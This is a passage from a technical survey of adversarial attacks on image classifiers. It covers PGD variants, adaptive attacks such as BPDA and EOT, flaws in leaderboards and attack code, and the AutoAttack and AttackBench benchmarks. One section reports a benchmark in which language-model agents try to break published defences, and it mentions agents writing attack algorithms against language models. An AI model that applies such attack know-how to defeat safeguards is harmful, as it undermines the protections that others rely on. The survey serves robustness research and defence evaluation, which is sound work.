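for the whole run, then takes the next class. With ten classes, it needs nine runs to try every wrong class once. An attacker with less computing time can restrict it to the wrong classes with the highest logits. The attack is still untargeted, since it accepts any wrong answer.

This removes the problem in the one-dimensional example from Gowal and colleagues, where two runs of ordinary PGD succeed only 75% of the time. Suppose that the correct class is 0 and that the attacker may shift the input by any δ between −1 and 1. To put illustrative numbers on the example, let the logits differ as follows:

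z₁ − z₀ = 0.9δ − 1

z₂ − z₀ = −1.1δ − 1

At δ = 1, class 1 comes within 0.1 of the correct class but does not pass it. At δ = −1, class 2 is ahead by 0.1, so this input is an adversarial example. The margin loss is the higher of the two wrong classes' scores minus the correct class's score, and its graph is a V with the lowest point at δ = 0. A run that starts right of zero climbs to δ = 1 and fails, while one that starts left of zero climbs to δ = −1 and succeeds. MultiTargeted does one run for each wrong class, and the run for class 2 succeeds from any starting point because its loss rises in a straight line all the way to δ = −1.

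Ordinary PGD can have much worse odds than this. In a second example from Gowal and colleagues, only a small part of the range slopes towards the adversarial example. Two runs then find it 25% of the time, so a single run has about a 13% chance.

The same reasoning leads to a theorem about linear models. It requires the set of allowed inputs to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed inputs stays inside the set. The ℓ∞ bound meets this condition. For a linear model with C classes, MultiTargeted then always finds the worst allowed change within C − 1 runs. The reason is that the order of two maximisations makes no difference to the result:

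max over δ of [ max over t of (z_t − z_y) ] = max over t of [ max over δ of (z_t − z_y) ]

Ordinary PGD works on the left-hand side. The maximum of several linear functions can have several peaks, as the V in the example does, so the result depends on the starting point. MultiTargeted works on the right-hand side, where each run climbs a single linear function. On a convex set, a linear function has no lower peak where the run could get stuck. The theorem also covers a non-linear network if it is linear throughout the allowed region around an image.

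Real networks meet that condition only approximately. When a network maps the allowed region to a non-convex set of outputs, Gowal and colleagues can't prove that MultiTargeted is better, and they constructed cases in which ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed.

They also measured the problem in random linear classifiers with three classes. Across a million repetitions, two runs of ordinary PGD found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. The rate fell to 92.39% when the attacker could reach only one of the two wrong classes. Good classifiers tend to have few reachable wrong classes, so ordinary PGD is most likely to miss adversarial examples on the models that resist attack best.

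On four robust CIFAR-10 models, the MultiTargeted attack reduced accuracy more than tuned PGD did with the same amount of computation. Running it once per class worked better than hundreds of ordinary PGD runs, and further PGD restarts made little difference.

Gowal and colleagues tested whether these models are close to linear by computing the gradients of the logits at 100 random points around each of ten test images. A linear model has the same gradients everywhere. On the CIFAR-10 models, the gradients lay mostly along a few directions, which suggests nearly linear behaviour. Mądry's MNIST network was less linear, and there MultiTargeted did worse than ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation, leaving 88.89% accuracy compared with 88.49%. On a much smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly, MultiTargeted did better, leaving 73.56% compared with 74.13% for ordinary PGD.

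### Choosing better starting points

Tashiro and colleagues found that a robust model produces nearly the same logits at all of ordinary PGD's random starting points, so the runs tend to repeat one another. They proposed output-diversified initialisation as a remedy.

1. Draw a random weight w_c between −1 and 1 for each class c.
2. Take a few gradient steps, usually two, that raise the weighted sum of the logits, Σ w_c z_c, while staying inside the bound.
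3. Run PGD from the resulting image.
4. Draw new weights for the next restart.

One run might therefore start with a higher logit for "truck" and a lower one for "frog", and the next with a different combination. On a CIFAR-10 model, this raised the average distance between the logits of two starting points from 0.38 to 6.41, while two steps of ordinary PGD raised it only to 0.43.

To keep the comparison fair, Tashiro and colleagues subtracted the two extra steps from the PGD run that followed. With 20 steps and 20 restarts, the new starting points lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%. On the MNIST network, they lowered accuracy by only 0.10 points. A single diversified start was sometimes worse than a random one because its random direction may not help the attack, so the method needs several restarts.

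A better attack can also change which defence seems strongest. Tashiro and colleagues tested six other published CIFAR-10 defences with both kinds of starting point. One ranked third under ordinary PGD, with 56.49% accuracy, and last under the new attack, with 39.52%.

The interval attack chooses its starting points based on the network's output over a region of inputs instead of the gradient at a single point. It computes two parallel linear bounds that provably enclose the output everywhere in a small region around the current image, then moves along the slope they share (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*). For example, if the output for inputs x between 0 and 1 lies between 2x and 2x + 3, the slope is 2.

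Bounds over a very small region add little to the ordinary gradient, while bounds over a large one are too loose to point in the right direction. The attack therefore enlarges the region in steps until the bounds no longer rule out a wrong answer or the region reaches half of ε. After a limited number of moves based on these bounds, the attack switches to PGD to search nearby for an actual adversarial example.

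Wang and colleagues used this method to challenge the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. On two MNIST images, PGD failed from all 100,000 random starting points, while the interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of them. This refutes the conjecture for those two images, but Wang and colleagues had picked them from the images on which PGD failed and their own attack succeeded. Over the whole test set, the interval attack reduced accuracy to 88.42%, only 120 fewer correctly classified images than under the organisers' PGD with 50 restarts, so the conjecture held up fairly well for average accuracy.

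### New methods and larger budgets

A higher place on these boards may reflect more computation rather than a better method. The organisers received only a file of finished images, which doesn't show how much computation went into it. The 2021 CVPR contest capped the number of gradient computations, but an entrant here could run any number of restarts, try many settings and keep the most successful version of each image. The description of one of Zheng's MNIST entries, from January 2019, includes "merging multiple hyperparameters". That entry reduced the model's accuracy to 88.56%, which is 23 fewer correctly classified images than with Zheng's first entry.

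Gowal and colleagues showed how far an attacker could get this way without a new method. The organisers' PGD attack on MNIST, with 100 steps and 50 restarts, took up to 5,000 gradient computations per image. With the same number of computations but better settings for the step size, the loss and the rule that turns gradients into steps, they lowered the accuracy from 89.62% to 89.03%. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, or up to 1.8 million gradient computations per image, they reached 88.21%. Tuning reduced the number of correctly classified images by 59, and extra computation reduced it by another 82. The total of 141 compares with a fall of 162 images in the leading score over nearly four years.

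The 88.21% would have put ordinary PGD at the top of the MNIST board in August 2019, and no entry beat it until February 2020. The score that appears on the board for MultiTargeted, 88.36%, comes from a version that also spends some of its runs on the margin loss. Gowal and colleagues reported these results for the models with public leaderboards:

| Attack | Mądry, MNIST | Mądry, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, CIFAR-10 |
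|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, tuned | 88.21% | 44.51% | 53.70% |
| MultiTargeted | 88.43% | 44.05% | 53.07% |
| MultiTargeted with margin-loss runs added | 88.36% | 44.03% | 53.07% |
| All three, pooled image by image | 88.18% | 44.03% | 53.05% |

Ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted had the same budget in each column, and the combined version had about 11% more. Ordinary PGD beat MultiTargeted by 22 images on MNIST, but MultiTargeted was ahead by 46 and 63 images on the two CIFAR-10 models.

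On CIFAR-10, extra computation could not make up for the weaker loss. Tuned PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts left Mądry's network with 45.18% accuracy. The 44.51% in the table took 900 times as many gradient computations and fooled the network on only 67 more images. Tashiro and colleagues reached 44.45% with only 400 gradient computations per image. They reached 44.00% with up to 3,000, while the 44.03% in the table took up to 200,000. Both new methods were therefore real improvements on CIFAR-10, while on MNIST much of the progress came from tuning and computing time.

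Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores and no gradients, led the MNIST board for a month in early 2020. Tuned PGD had already reached a lower accuracy than Square Attack's 88.25%, so the gradient-based entries on the board were weaker than they could have been. The ranking could again mislead here, because a gradient-free attack outperforming gradient-based ones can be a sign of gradient masking.

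Comparisons in papers can have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues reported that the interval attack succeeded on 11.6% of images on Mądry's MNIST network and PGD on 7.2%, a relative gain of 61%. But the organisers' PGD with 50 restarts had already caused errors on 10.4%, and tuned PGD later reached 11.8%. Wang and colleagues report equal running times only for two simpler networks, where the interval attack had success rates of 56.2% and 44.4%, compared with 39.2% and 34.4% for PGD. These results are better evidence for the method than its place on the leaderboard.

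Three days after entering the attack that left 44.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Zheng supplied a fairer baseline by entering ordinary 20-step PGD with ten restarts, which left 45.21%. The new attack fooled the model on 233 more images than the organisers' single run of PGD, but on only 50 more than PGD with restarts.

The way an attacker divides up the computation also affects the result. On the TRADES CIFAR-10 board, PGD with 1,000 steps reduced the model's accuracy to 56.43%, causing only 18 more errors than PGD with 20 steps. Gowal and colleagues split 1,000 gradient computations into 20 runs of 50 steps, with tuned settings, and reduced accuracy to 54.05%.

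An attack's rank can also depend heavily on the target. On one day in August 2021, Hong Lei entered the attack ITA on both TRADES boards. ITA took first place on MNIST by one image and eighth place on CIFAR-10, 93 images behind the leader.

Some gaps between entries are small enough to be due to chance. The top three scores on the TRADES CIFAR-10 board are 52.92%, 52.94% and 52.95%. When Tashiro and colleagues ran a short attack five times with identical settings, random starting points made the best and worst results differ by up to 12 images. With their longer attack, the difference was only about one image, so the effect of chance depends on how thoroughly each entrant searched.

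All these scores are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, however much computation the attacks used. This holds even if an attack was tuned on the test images, because each success is still a failure of the model on that image. Problems arise when researchers use the ranking to choose an attack for another model, which they may have to test with far less computing time.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

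Computing time still limits how researchers test models. According to *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), AutoAttack took about 115 and 177 hours on one graphics processor to test the two leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench.

Some attacks are designed to avoid the extra computation of repeated runs. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu estimated that trying every wrong class, or combining several attacks, raises the worst-case computation about tenfold. Their attack trains additional classifiers on the features that the network's inner layers compute, and uses these classifiers' losses to help guide each gradient step. It matched the leading score on the TRADES CIFAR-10 board at the time.

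Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared attacks limited to 100 steps without restarts. They argued that no single loss works best on every model, and that alternating between losses during a run makes the attack less dependent on the choice of loss. Their alternating attack beat the single-loss versions on all 25 models they tested.

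A budget of one run puts some methods at a disadvantage. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that both MultiTargeted and output-diversified starts are meant to be run with several restarts. The attacks' ranking can therefore change with the budget, even when every attack gets the same budget.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) built a general benchmark that compares attacks given the same amount of computation. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code, on five CIFAR-10 models. They also tested a smaller selection of the attacks on four ImageNet models.

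AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. A typical PGD step needs one of each, so the limit allows about 1,000 steps. AttackBench wraps the model in code that counts the passes, stops the attack at the limit, and keeps the best adversarial example found by then.

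The benchmark does not fix ε. It records the smallest change with which each attack fools the model on each image, and uses these sizes to plot how accuracy falls as the bound grows. A stronger attack makes accuracy fall sooner, so the area under its curve is smaller. AttackBench also pools all the attacks by taking the smallest change that any of them found for each image. This pool stands in for the best possible attack, which nobody knows. An attack's score on one model is then

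optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the smallest bound at which the pooled attacks reduce accuracy to zero, A is the area under the attack's own curve and A* is the area under the pool's. An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 1, or 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. For example, if ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 0.1, then ρ · ε₀ = 0.09. With areas of 0.036 for the attack and 0.03 for the pool, the score is 0.054 / 0.06 = 90%. The final ranking uses the average over several models, which reduces the advantage of an attack that suits only one of them.

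For ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, two versions of APGD ranked first and second, with 97.6% and 97.5%. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the first-place version targets several wrong classes in turn, as MultiTargeted does. BIM, an iterative gradient attack from 2016, came third with 94.6%. No attack reached 100% on any type of bound, so pooling attacks still improves on the best single attack.

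The choice of software sometimes affected the score far more than the choice of attack. For ℓ∞ changes on ImageNet, APGD scored 97.0% in one library and 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two versions used different losses by default. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 bound, which limits the total change summed over all pixel values, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while a version in another library scored about 26%. That library's version used five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes before it could try smaller changes. Some other implementations crashed because of programming errors.

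AttackBench's rankings depend on its attack settings and compute budget. The attacks ran mostly with default settings, which a careful attacker would tune. Running times also differed between attacks given the same number of passes. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ bound, the original APGD code took about two and a half times as long as the best PGD implementation. The budget is also small compared with those on the older leaderboards. It allows about 1,000 gradient computations per image, while the tuned PGD attack that left 88.21% accuracy on MNIST used up to 1.8 million. An attack that needs many restarts may therefore rank low in AttackBench but still give a tighter bound on a model's robust accuracy when computing time is plentiful.

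## Attacks built for one defence, by researchers and by AI agents

Most attacks on the older leaderboards, and those in AttackBench, are general methods that follow a model's gradient. Gradient masking makes them fail against many published defences that are not robust. To test such a defence properly, researchers build an adaptive attack, designed for that defence alone.

### Working around a broken gradient

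Athalye and colleagues introduced a technique for this called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It suits defences that clean up an image x with a function g before passing it to a classifier f, so that the output is f(g(x)). For example, if g rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 10, pixel values of 102 and 103 both become 100. A tiny change to such a pixel therefore has no effect on the output, and the computed gradient is zero.

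BPDA relies on the fact that g changes the image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the whole defence to get its output, but computes the gradient as if g were not there:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z) at z = g(x)

In the example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 100. If brightening the pixel raises the loss there, two steps of size 2 take the real pixel from 102 to 106. The function g then rounds it to 110, so the classifier's input changes for the first time.

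An attacker can also use BPDA on a layer in the middle of a network by finding a smooth function that behaves similarly and substituting it for the layer only when computing the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used the substitute to compute the output, the attack failed completely on one defence and was far less effective on another. Because the gradients are approximate, the attack often needs more steps.

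If a defence shifts or blurs each image at random, the attacker can compute the gradient for many random draws and follow the average, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that were claimed, but not proven, to have white-box robustness. Seven relied on broken gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, under the threat model stated in each paper.

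The remaining two defences used adversarial training, which avoided broken gradients in both cases. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was fairly robust, keeping 47% accuracy under the new attacks at a perturbation bound of about 8/255, which was consistent with its authors' claim. The other defence, which trained a second model partly on attacks generated from a first one, kept only 15% at half that bound.

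### Listing claims beside outside tests

The website robust-ml lists white-box defences alongside analyses by outsiders, so readers of a defence paper can check whether someone has since broken the defence. It gives each defence's dataset, threat model, accuracy on unaltered images and claimed robustness. Anyone can submit a defence or an analysis, but the code for either must be public. The list has 17 entries from 14 papers, the most recent from 2019.

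Unlike the leaderboards, the site does not rank anything, and its claims would be hard to rank because they use different measures and bounds. The entry for defensive distillation gives the attacker's success rate, while others give the accuracy on all images or only on those the model originally got right. But the list does make some suspicious claims easy to spot. For example, the denoiser that won the defence track of the 2017 competition, and later turned out not to be robust, is listed with 75% accuracy both with and without an attack.

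Athalye and colleagues tested three of the listed CIFAR-10 defences at almost exactly the bound in the list, 8/255:

| Defence | No attack | Claimed under attack | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 90% | 79% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 90% | 70% | 9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87% | 46% | 47% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, and PixelDefend cleans the image with a generative model. Both papers also proposed adding adversarial training, which the figures in the last column leave out. Some of the gap may come from testing a weaker version, but the new mechanisms provided almost no robustness by themselves.

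### Breaking a defence step by step

Researchers who proposed defences responded by designing their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one.

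The researchers picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general. But they chose the defences before attacking them and reported every result. They also needed no new techniques. In many cases, the developers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence.

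One of the thirteen was a defence by Verma and Swami based on error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a few wrong bits can be corrected. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones. A separate network predicts each bit, and the defence chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' outputs. For example, if the codeword for "cat" is 0011 and the one for "dog" is 1100, outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 still mean "cat", even though the last output is closer to 0 than to 1. Since each network learns a different task, a change that fools one should not fool the others.

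Tramèr and colleagues attacked it as follows.

1. **Look for warning signs.** Verma and Swami had reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any picture into flat grey. They took the decline in accuracy up to that point as evidence against gradient masking. But a working attack would have left the model with no such accuracy at all.
2. **Find the cause in the code.** Each network's output went through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The program then took a logarithm, converted the results into probabilities and took another logarithm to get the loss. Such a chain is numerically unstable. For instance, the sigmoid turns 20 into 0.999999998, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient disappears.
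3. **Change what the attack optimises.** Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm that followed them, and replaced the usual loss with one based on the margin between raw scores. This reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to below 20% at ε = 0.031.
4. **Strengthen the attack.** They targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class and 100 steps per run, and accepted an adversarial example from any step. Accuracy fell below 5%, compared with the 57% that Verma and Swami had reported.
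5. **Let others confirm it.** Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or adversarial examples to the authors of all thirteen defences. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied, and all twelve agreed that the attacks worked.

The final attack used at most 4,500 gradient computations per image, fewer than the 5,000 used in the organisers' attack on the MNIST challenge network. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the third step, before any of the extra runs.

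Another defence, which combined several networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes, had seemed robust because it was tested with poor attack settings. The original evaluation used PGD with only ten steps and found 48.4% accuracy at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three runs per image to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves towards the original along the boundary between classes. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

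Some of the thirteen defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. One adds random noise to the image and checks whether the logits change more than they would for an ordinary image. Examples made with PGD stand out because the model is too confident about them. Examples from attacks that look for the smallest possible change also stand out, because they lie so close to the class boundary that noise easily pushes them back over it.

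Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing an ordinary image from another class and altering the attacked image until its logits matched those of the ordinary one. When they also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none of their examples. The detector's original paper had reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

AutoAttack cannot test a detector like this without modification. Croce and Hein had run it on four of the other defences in the study, and it only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. They argued that this is unavoidable, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They recommended using a standard set of attacks as a sanity check and focusing on attacks designed for each defence.

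### Adding a defence to adversarial training

Several of the papers had combined a new defence with adversarial training and reported better results than with adversarial training alone. The adaptive attacks gave a different picture on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Added to adversarial training | Reported | After adaptive attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% | – |
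| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the predictions. It barely improved the underlying model's robustness. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. It left the model less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because ME-Net also weakens the attack used in training.

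K-winners-take-all, the extreme case, keeps the largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept. This makes the loss jump, and the gradient at one point doesn't show how the loss behaves nearby. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step of their attack.

The k-winners-take-all paper had instead relied on transfer attacks to show that its defence worked. Tramèr and colleagues noted that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can seldom disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. The hidden-weight phase of the CIFAR-10 challenge had the same limitation.

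An adaptive attack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One of the thirteen defences used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. They thought little further reduction was possible, because the defence was simple and because doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They acknowledged that they had based this judgement on experiments and had not proved it.

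### When the attack breaks the rules

An attack that exceeds the allowed bound can make a defence look less robust than it is. This happened with the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan.

The defence makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds noise to them and feeds them into one network. Small classifiers make predictions from many of the network's inner layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no layer dominates because it is very confident. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers and uses the third-highest remaining score for each class, so an attacker has to fool at least three layers.

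Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their defence with AutoAttack at a bound of 8/255 and reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The defence did not use adversarial training. They also pointed out that attacks on it produced changes a person could recognise. When they altered a plain grey image to make the model assign it to a particular class, features of that class appeared. They presented this as a side effect of robustness.

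In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr announced that an adaptive attack had reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. Fort tried to reproduce the attack, got inconsistent results and found a bug in the code. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains what went wrong.

The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. In each round, the code kept every pixel within 8 brightness steps of its value at the start of that round, instead of its value in the original image. A pixel with a value of 100 could therefore rise to 108 in the first round and 116 in the second. When Fort reran the code, the largest change grew from 8 steps after one round to 15.8 after two, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160,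 or 20 times the 8-step limit. That is more than half the brightness range, so near-zero accuracy was no evidence against the defence.

A simple automatic check would have caught the bug by comparing each finished image with the original, pixel by pixel, and rejecting any difference above 8/255. The attack would have failed this check after its second round. Mądry and colleagues ran such a check on every entry in 2017, so these images could not have appeared on their leaderboards. But the check can't show whether an attack within the limit would have succeeded, and that was still unknown when the bug was discovered.

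Zhang confirmed the error on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later. The four then corrected their report together with Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who had been testing the defence independently. The first version's title had stated that the defence "is not robust", while the new one is the more neutral *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) built up a legal attack in stages, each adding to the one before:

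| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

CrossMax had been masking the gradient. The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from building adversarial examples on a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then transferring them to the real defence. Transfer attacks can be strong when the substitute differs from the target only in the part that obstructs the attack. Zhang and colleagues also planted adversarial examples in the model to see whether the original evaluation could find them, and it found only 60%. This test already existed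 when the defence was published, and running it would have shown that AutoAttack was not enough.

The corrected figures come from only 100 test images per dataset, so they could be off by several percentage points, but not by enough to support the original claim. Fort's note had given a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under a legal attack, using a stronger version of the defence that draws on all 54 layers of the network. The larger models were not public, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own with the released code. The two results are therefore for different models, but neither is far above half of the 48% reported in 2024.

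Fort also questioned what a successful attack means here. At a lecture in November 2024, the audience saw two attacked images and a short list of possible classes, and mostly made the same mistakes as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If an attack changes what people see, the model's new answer is arguably not an error. But two images with so few possible answers are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found recognisable changes in only some of their own adversarial examples.

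Zhang and colleagues now recommend writing two programs. One runs the attack and saves the finished images, and the other loads those images and tests them against the original defence and data. The 2017 challenges worked in essentially the same way, except that the second program belonged to someone other than the attacker.

### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could replace attacks designed by hand. By the time of the *Ensemble everything everywhere* dispute, Zhang and colleagues said that breaking a defence mainly meant applying known techniques rigorously until it failed. AI agents, language models that can run code and act on the results, might be able to do this. Carlini and Tramèr, who worked on both studies, helped build a benchmark to test whether they can.

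In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) narrowed more than 600,000 research papers down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and came with code. They got the defences from only 46 of these papers to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 implementations from a Google self-study course, which are published defences rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible.

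For each defence, the agent can receive the paper, the code, a working version of the model, 1,000 images and a bound on how much it may alter them. The bound is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The agent has to return altered images within the bound, and the attack succeeds if the model's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that divides the task into four stages: run the defence on an image, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and turn this single-step attack into one with many steps. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 research implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

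Many of the agent's failures came from ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other failures showed a poor grasp of the attack. In one case, the agent replaced a component that had no gradient with one that returned the sum of the pixel values. When a defence masked its gradient, the agent never found a way around the masking. Adding a published attack on the defence to the agent's instructions did not help much.

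In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer models. The table combines results from both versions:

| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research implementations. Testing only on the exercises would have missed most of the progress between the two models.

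Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not settle whether the published defence works, because they sometimes used simplified versions or poor settings. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% accuracy without an attack, and the best entry on its leaderboard leaves 44.00%, just over half, so by the benchmark's rule nobody has broken it. If other defences in the collection are similarly robust, even a perfect attacker would score below 100%.

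The results are also from the first half of 2025, and language models have become far better at long programming tasks since then. *Claudini* (March 2026) reports that AI agents wrote new white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though against language models, not image classifiers. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. This suggests that they were mostly improving and recombining known ideas, but adaptive attacks on image classifiers have required little more than that since 2020.

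### Testing defences that nobody had tested

Carlini and colleagues note that the field does not usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once. Other researchers may never attack a defence that is neither prominent nor a good illustration of a wider problem. In early 2025, an AI agent's attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1, so trying all 75 defences would have cost about $40 to $280. At these prices, a conference or leaderboard could use an agent to attack every submitted defence, and authors could do the same before submitting.

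A successful attack by an agent is as convincing as one by a person, since anyone can check that the images stay within the perturbation bound and run them through the model. A failed attack may be very weak evidence that the defence is robust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 research implementations, and in 20 of these cases it never got the defence running in the required form, so those defences were never attacked. A report that a defence survived an agent therefore has to include how far the agent got, and ideally whether the agent can find adversarial examples planted in the same model.

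Making attacks easier to build also doesn't help when a defence's code no longer runs. Carlini and colleagues spent up to a few hours on each of the 211 papers and had to leave out 165, mostly because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. Agents that are good at repairing old software could get the code for many of these papers running.

Routine use of agents would also let authors keep adjusting a defence until a particular agent fails to break it, which may produce a defence that is hard only for that agent. Tramèr and colleagues' argument about fixed attacks would then apply to the agent too, though less strongly, because an agent can read the code and change its approach. Authors could reduce this risk by running the final test with an agent they had not used during development.

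## RobustBench and claims of state-of-the-art robustness

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks models under one attack, whereas the leaderboards of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues each rank attacks on one model.

By then, researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. Croce and colleagues thought the older boards gave little help with this. Two well-known models per dataset are a small sample, and repeated testing on the same two may produce attacks that work well only on them. The robust-ml list covered more defences but relied on volunteers, who tested them too rarely. The RobustBench maintainers therefore do the testing themselves with AutoAttack and use outside attacks as a supplement.

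Because RobustBench ranks models rather than attacks, first place means only that the attacks fooled that model least often, whereas the top attack on an older board has been shown to cause errors on particular images.

### AutoAttack's four parts

Badly chosen attack settings often make a model look robust, so Croce and Hein wanted a test that leaves the user nothing to choose. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

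| Attack | Method | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | PGD that adjusts its own step size | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD | the same, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 900 steps |
| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong classes | 900 steps |
| Square Attack | random search without gradients | 5,000 queries |

Each attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks failed on. In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a model classified 46 of 50 images correctly. The first attack fooled it on 19 of these and the second on one of the remaining 27, leaving 26 of the 50 correct (52%). PGD with a software library's default settings had left 29 correct.

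APGD removes the need to pick a step size. It works as follows.

1. Start with a step of 2ε, which is long enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.
2. Check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the last check left the step size alone and the highest loss found has not risen since.
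4. After halving, continue from the image with the highest loss so far.

APGD first searches the whole allowed region, then concentrates on the most promising part. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the usual loss and on 37 with the margin loss. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, on which very large steps worked best.

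The targeted version also replaces the loss. If a model's logits are very large, the gradient of the usual loss can vanish, as in the model by Atzmon and co-authors. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by another gap between logits, so their scale cancels out:

DLR = −( z_y − max over t ≠ y of z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

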